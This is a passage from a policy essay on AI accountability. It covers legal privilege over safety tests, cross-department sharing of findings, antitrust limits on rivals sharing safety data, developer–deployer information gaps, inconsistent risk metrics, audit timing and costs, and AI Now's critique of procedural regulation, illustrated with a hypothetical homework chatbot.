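Even giving an outsider a summary may waive the company's privilege over the full report. Privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts. The parents' lawyer can question employees about the missing warnings, even if the employees learned about them from a privileged document. The company may therefore learn less from its tests and still lose the case.

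The best evidence that this happens comes from computer security. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers and people who work in security, risk and insurance. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, they found that lawyers shape both risk assessments and incident reports to avoid leaving a paper trail. Route Fifty's article on the study, *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), says lawyers became stricter about limiting written reports and recommendations after a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its forensic report on a theft of data from 100 million customers. That made it harder for companies to learn from attacks and for insurers to tell which defences worked. Lawyers for AI developers face much the same choice about what to put in writing, though the developers may behave differently.

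Congress could remove part of the problem by letting AI developers give privileged documents to regulators and approved auditors without losing the privilege against anyone else, as American banks already can with their supervisors. The rule should protect the lawyers' analysis but not the test results, which the boy's parents need to prove their case. American patient-safety law draws a similar line by letting hospitals send their analysis of a medical error to a safety organisation in confidence, while the patient's medical record stays available to a court.

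In the meantime, a company can keep counts and test cases in its ordinary records and its lawyers' opinions about liability in a separate memo. It should also act on what it finds. Eichen and colleagues note that opponents look for companies that tested their products but can't show they acted on the results.

### Findings that stay in one department

Findings can fail to reach other teams in a company not only because of lawyers but also because a different department may run each tool. A policy team may run the consultation, a safety team the red-teaming and a compliance team the audit, while product managers write the impact assessment and lawyers handle incidents. A finding can get lost between any two of these five departments.

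Berrick found that companies were increasingly forming groups from several departments to gather information about a system. More of them were also naming teams to monitor AI risk, but they disagreed about whether one team should be responsible for all of it. The privacy departments that often lead the work usually aren't equipped to do it alone and need support from senior executives.

Holding shared meetings doesn't guarantee that people will share their findings. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers who worked on AI ethics. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they had relied on. Those who raised problems also took a personal risk. Companies sometimes cut whole ethics teams. The AI Now Institute,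 which studies the power of technology companies, noted in 2023 that Twitter had dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and that Microsoft had laid off an entire AI ethics team that March.

These interviews explain how findings fail to reach the departments that need them, but not how often. An auditor could measure that with little effort by picking 20 findings from the past year and asking each department that needed them when it heard about them. OpenAI's response to its agents' message board would clearly have failed such a test, because on-call staff knew about the board and the leaders of incident response didn't.

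The simplest remedy is one register of findings, visible by default to every team that works on the product, with a named person who chases overdue items. At the release meeting, staff should review the unresolved items before anyone approves a launch. A register won't protect an employee who brings bad news about a popular product, so the person who keeps the register shouldn't report to the product's manager.

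### Comparing notes with rivals

Two makers of homework chatbots could save each other weeks of work by sharing test questions and descriptions of incidents, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. They would normally apply the rule of reason to a shared list of test questions about painkillers. A promise that neither company would release a new version until both had passed the test would be much riskier, because it would limit competition between them whatever their motive.

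Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint testing and from sharing information. There is some evidence that developers are unsure what the law allows. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but weren't sure how much they could lawfully share. They went ahead despite this doubt, but sharing this kind of information protects their own products. It is harder to know how much safety work antitrust law has prevented, since companies have other reasons to keep embarrassing test results from rivals.

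On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The alleged agreement took place largely in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably.

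The plaintiffs treat public statements about safety as evidence of a conspiracy, so a cautious lawyer might cancel a meeting about something much less contentious. The suit isn't about shared tests or incident reports, and the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had seen the difficulty coming. His essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start. Washington was mostly unsympathetic:

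- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.
- The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* put it.

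Interest had been greater earlier in the year, when senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption for competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert answers published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another cited a case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work, an argument the Supreme Court rejected.

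The Chamber doesn't say how many experts answered, and it asked about the hardest kind of cooperation. Swapping test questions is simpler, so guidance on it should be easier to write. There is currently a gap in guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) complains that companies lost the "safety zones" in the government's 2000 guidelines when the Biden administration withdrew them. The Justice Department and the FTC were working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

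*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge the plan but wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. A federal law on joint research gives more protection to companies that register a qualifying project, because courts must then apply the rule of reason and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. Lawfare also suggests that Congress could copy the exemption it created for sharing information about cyberattacks.

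The most practical way to share test results and incident reports is probably through a neutral body that collects them from each company, removes prices, customers' names and release dates, and passes on the rest. Each company would then decide separately what to do. This limits what sharing can achieve, because a company that finds a serious fault still can't make its rivals agree to fix theirs before launch.

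### The developer knows the model and the deployer knows the use

Suppose that on a Tuesday, pupils start getting wrong answers about caffeine tablets. The homework company knows it changed nothing that week. The developer of the underlying model knows it released an update on Monday, but it can't see the company's instructions or what the pupils are asking. Each has only part of the information needed to explain the errors, and each has a motive to blame the other.

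The same split makes the first impact assessment incomplete. People who sent comments to the US government disagreed about whether developers or deployers should carry the burden. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) cites one group that wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers because their decisions matter most to the public. Others stressed that developers make critical early choices and know things nobody else does. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable and should share information with each other. Developers would explain the intended uses, and deployers would report what they had changed and how people were affected. NTIA left the exact division of responsibility to others.

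*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) uses a hypothetical security system to show what happens without that exchange. One company supplies the model, another provides access to it, a third assembles the product and a fourth organisation uses it to look for threats in public messages. Over time, users begin monitoring whole populations. Analysts discover that certain prompts make the model guess people's politics, and some users find ways around the safeguards. An internal audit at any one of the four could miss these problems, because the auditors can't see how the model behaves further up the chain or what users do further down.

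In the paper's thought experiment about an alternative, the company that provides access notices the unusual volume, the model's supplier has already documented the model's tendency to guess sensitive facts, and the company that assembled the product notices that its use has changed. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is hard to build and needs a body to combine the signals. It predicts that without such a body, and without common ways to evaluate systems, private arrangements will fragment or fall under the control of the dominant companies.

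Contracts can supply some of what is missing. The homework company could ask for notice before each update, the right to stay on the old version for a month, and the name of an engineer who will answer within a day if a pupil is hurt. In return, it would report its confirmed failures to the developer. Berrick suggests that deployers ask suppliers fewer questions, find someone there who knows the answers and, where necessary, look for a different model.

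A small company has little power to negotiate contract terms, so minimum terms set by law would work better. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, though many open-source models are exempt. Requirements for those companies to send information back to the developers are much less consistent.

### Results that don't fit together

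Even two companies that want to cooperate may be unable to use each other's numbers. Take the homework chatbot's limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations. If each conversation contains five answers about doses, that is about 1 in 50,000 answers. If a pupil has 20 such conversations in a year, and each carries the same separate risk, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or about 1 pupil in 500

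All three figures describe the same chatbot, but the largest is 100 times the smallest. If the developer reports failures per answer, the red team per conversation and the complaints department per pupil, somebody may conclude that the product has become much worse or much better when nothing has changed.

Teams may also use conflicting severity scales. If one team rates problems from 1 to 5 with 5 as the worst, and another treats 1 as the worst, merging their lists can put the first team's most severe problems at the bottom. A result for one version of the model may also end up in the assessment of the next version.

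Companies don't use the same terms for these tools. Berrick reports that some governments treat "AI risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment" as synonyms while others distinguish them, and that organisations disagree about how either relates to a privacy assessment. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, identify incomplete documentation and a lack of standard measures as major barriers to audits. They add that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, so outsiders can't identify figures that don't match.

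It is tempting to fix this with one universal risk score. That would make the tables tidy, but it would mix up rare disasters with common annoyances and hide the choices behind the score. It is better for each tool to keep its own scale and pass on the raw counts with a short label:

In stored red-team tests, chatbot 2.1 failed to warn about a second medicine in 60 of 30,000 conversations. The record identifies the failure definition used (version 3, 14 October) and includes the date of the underlying model.

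Anyone can convert that result into another unit and see that it doesn't apply to version 2.2. If the company later changes the definition of failure, it can find every result that relied on the old one.

### A sequence that takes longer than the product lasts

A tool that depends on another's results has to run after it. Suppose the homework company needs two weeks for an assessment, four for consultation, three for red-teaming, one for repairs and four for an audit, for a total of 14 weeks. If it replaces the chatbot every eight weeks, the auditor will finish work on a version that pupils stopped using six weeks earlier. Running everything at once would take only four weeks, but then no tool could use another's results.

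Outside pressures make the schedule harder to keep. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point out that developers revise leading models without publishing a timetable, so a deployer may have to start again halfway through. The labels would have to come from developers who, as Verma and colleagues describe them, work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional.

Much of the sequence doesn't need repeating for every release. Parents' views about acceptable danger will usually stay the same across several versions of a chatbot, and a computer can rerun thousands of stored test questions overnight. An auditor could check governance once or twice a year, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and test a few versions chosen without warning. The company would then run the full sequence only for changes that create new kinds of harm, such as letting the chatbot search the web or remember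 a pupil's health problems.

That arrangement could miss a small update with large effects, so the overnight tests need some new questions each time. It also works only if a bad result can delay the release. If the marketing department has already announced the date, the release will probably go ahead even if the testers find problems.

### Costs that don't shrink with the company

As a hypothetical example, if one round of the sequence takes 40 working days of staff time and a company repeats it for each of its four major changes, the work takes 160 days a year. At 220 working days per employee, that is about 7% of all the labour in a company of ten, and less than 0.02% in a company of 5,000. The large company will probably have more complicated products and do more testing, but not 500 times as much. These figures leave out payments to auditors.

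Published estimates give only a rough idea of the actual cost. The $300,000 estimate for a limited audit applies to frontier developers. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system for the AI Act's high-risk rules would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Neither estimate covers small developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

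A developer whose model runs on computers it doesn't control usually can't see how people use the model, so it has no conversations to examine after an incident. It also can't withdraw a faulty version. Money alone won't give it a full set of accountability tools. It can test the model before release and keep an address for flaw reports, but the companies that build products on the model have to do most of the work after release.

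Many of the new laws exempt small developers altogether, which protects them from these costs but does nothing for a pupil who gets bad advice from a ten-person company's product. Sharing the work is a better remedy. Websites that host open-weight models could direct users to the shared FLARE-AI form for flaw reports, and public bodies could pay for test questions that anyone may use. A small deployer could also start from the developer's own test results and spend its money on testing what is specific to its product, although it would inherit any mistakes in those results.

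### AI Now's objection to the whole package

A package of accountability tools might suit the industry rather well, partly because heavy fixed costs favour big companies. Kak and Myers West (2023) argue in *AI Now 2023 Landscape* that a combination of audits, impact assessments and access to company data does suit the industry. They thought policymakers were adopting this combination as the main response to harm from AI.

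Critics mainly object that these tools regulate procedure. A company has to inspect, document and disclose, but it rarely faces a clear prohibition and can treat the paperwork as a routine expense. The tools also focus on faults inside a system. An auditor may find that a hiring program treats men and women alike without asking whether an employer should use such a program at all, or whether one company should control so much data.

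The AI Now Institute found signs that the industry saw the advantage. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others had launched their own auditing tools or assessment templates. In 2022 a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Congress that prescriptive regulation would be premature and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. Researchers and communities with little money did much of the work of finding harm, and companies could obstruct them. In August 2021, for example, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

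The usual reply is that legislatures need evidence to write strict rules, and these tools produce it. The institute partly concedes this, saying that assessments under European privacy law have produced documents that regulators can use, and that audits by journalists and independent researchers have been pivotal to campaigns against harmful AI. It also approves of inspections in which a regulator checks a company against a clearly stated standard, as Australia's competition authority did with the travel site Trivago's ranking algorithm.

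That reply is persuasive about what the tools could do, but their evidence has to reach someone willing to make a rule. Casper and colleagues found only one case of binding action among 211 adverse findings. In mid-September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and two weeks later the White House accord left companies to arrange their own audits. These events also fit the institute's warning well, but there might have been no rule even without the accord, so it isn't clear that the audits displaced anything. Amba Kak, now the AI Now Institute's co-executive director, called that month for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

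The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample, because it requires assessments and documentation but also bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Legislators evidently can do both, although they might have been stricter without the paperwork.

A law could reduce the danger by stating in advance what consequences the evidence will have. For instance, it could set a two-year trial in which companies may offer chatbots that advise teenagers about medicines if they publish audited failure rates. If the rates were still above a stated limit when the trial ended, a ban on dose advice to minors would take effect unless the legislature voted to lift it. Companies would then have to argue for an exception in public, and they couldn't postpone the ban by commissioning another audit.
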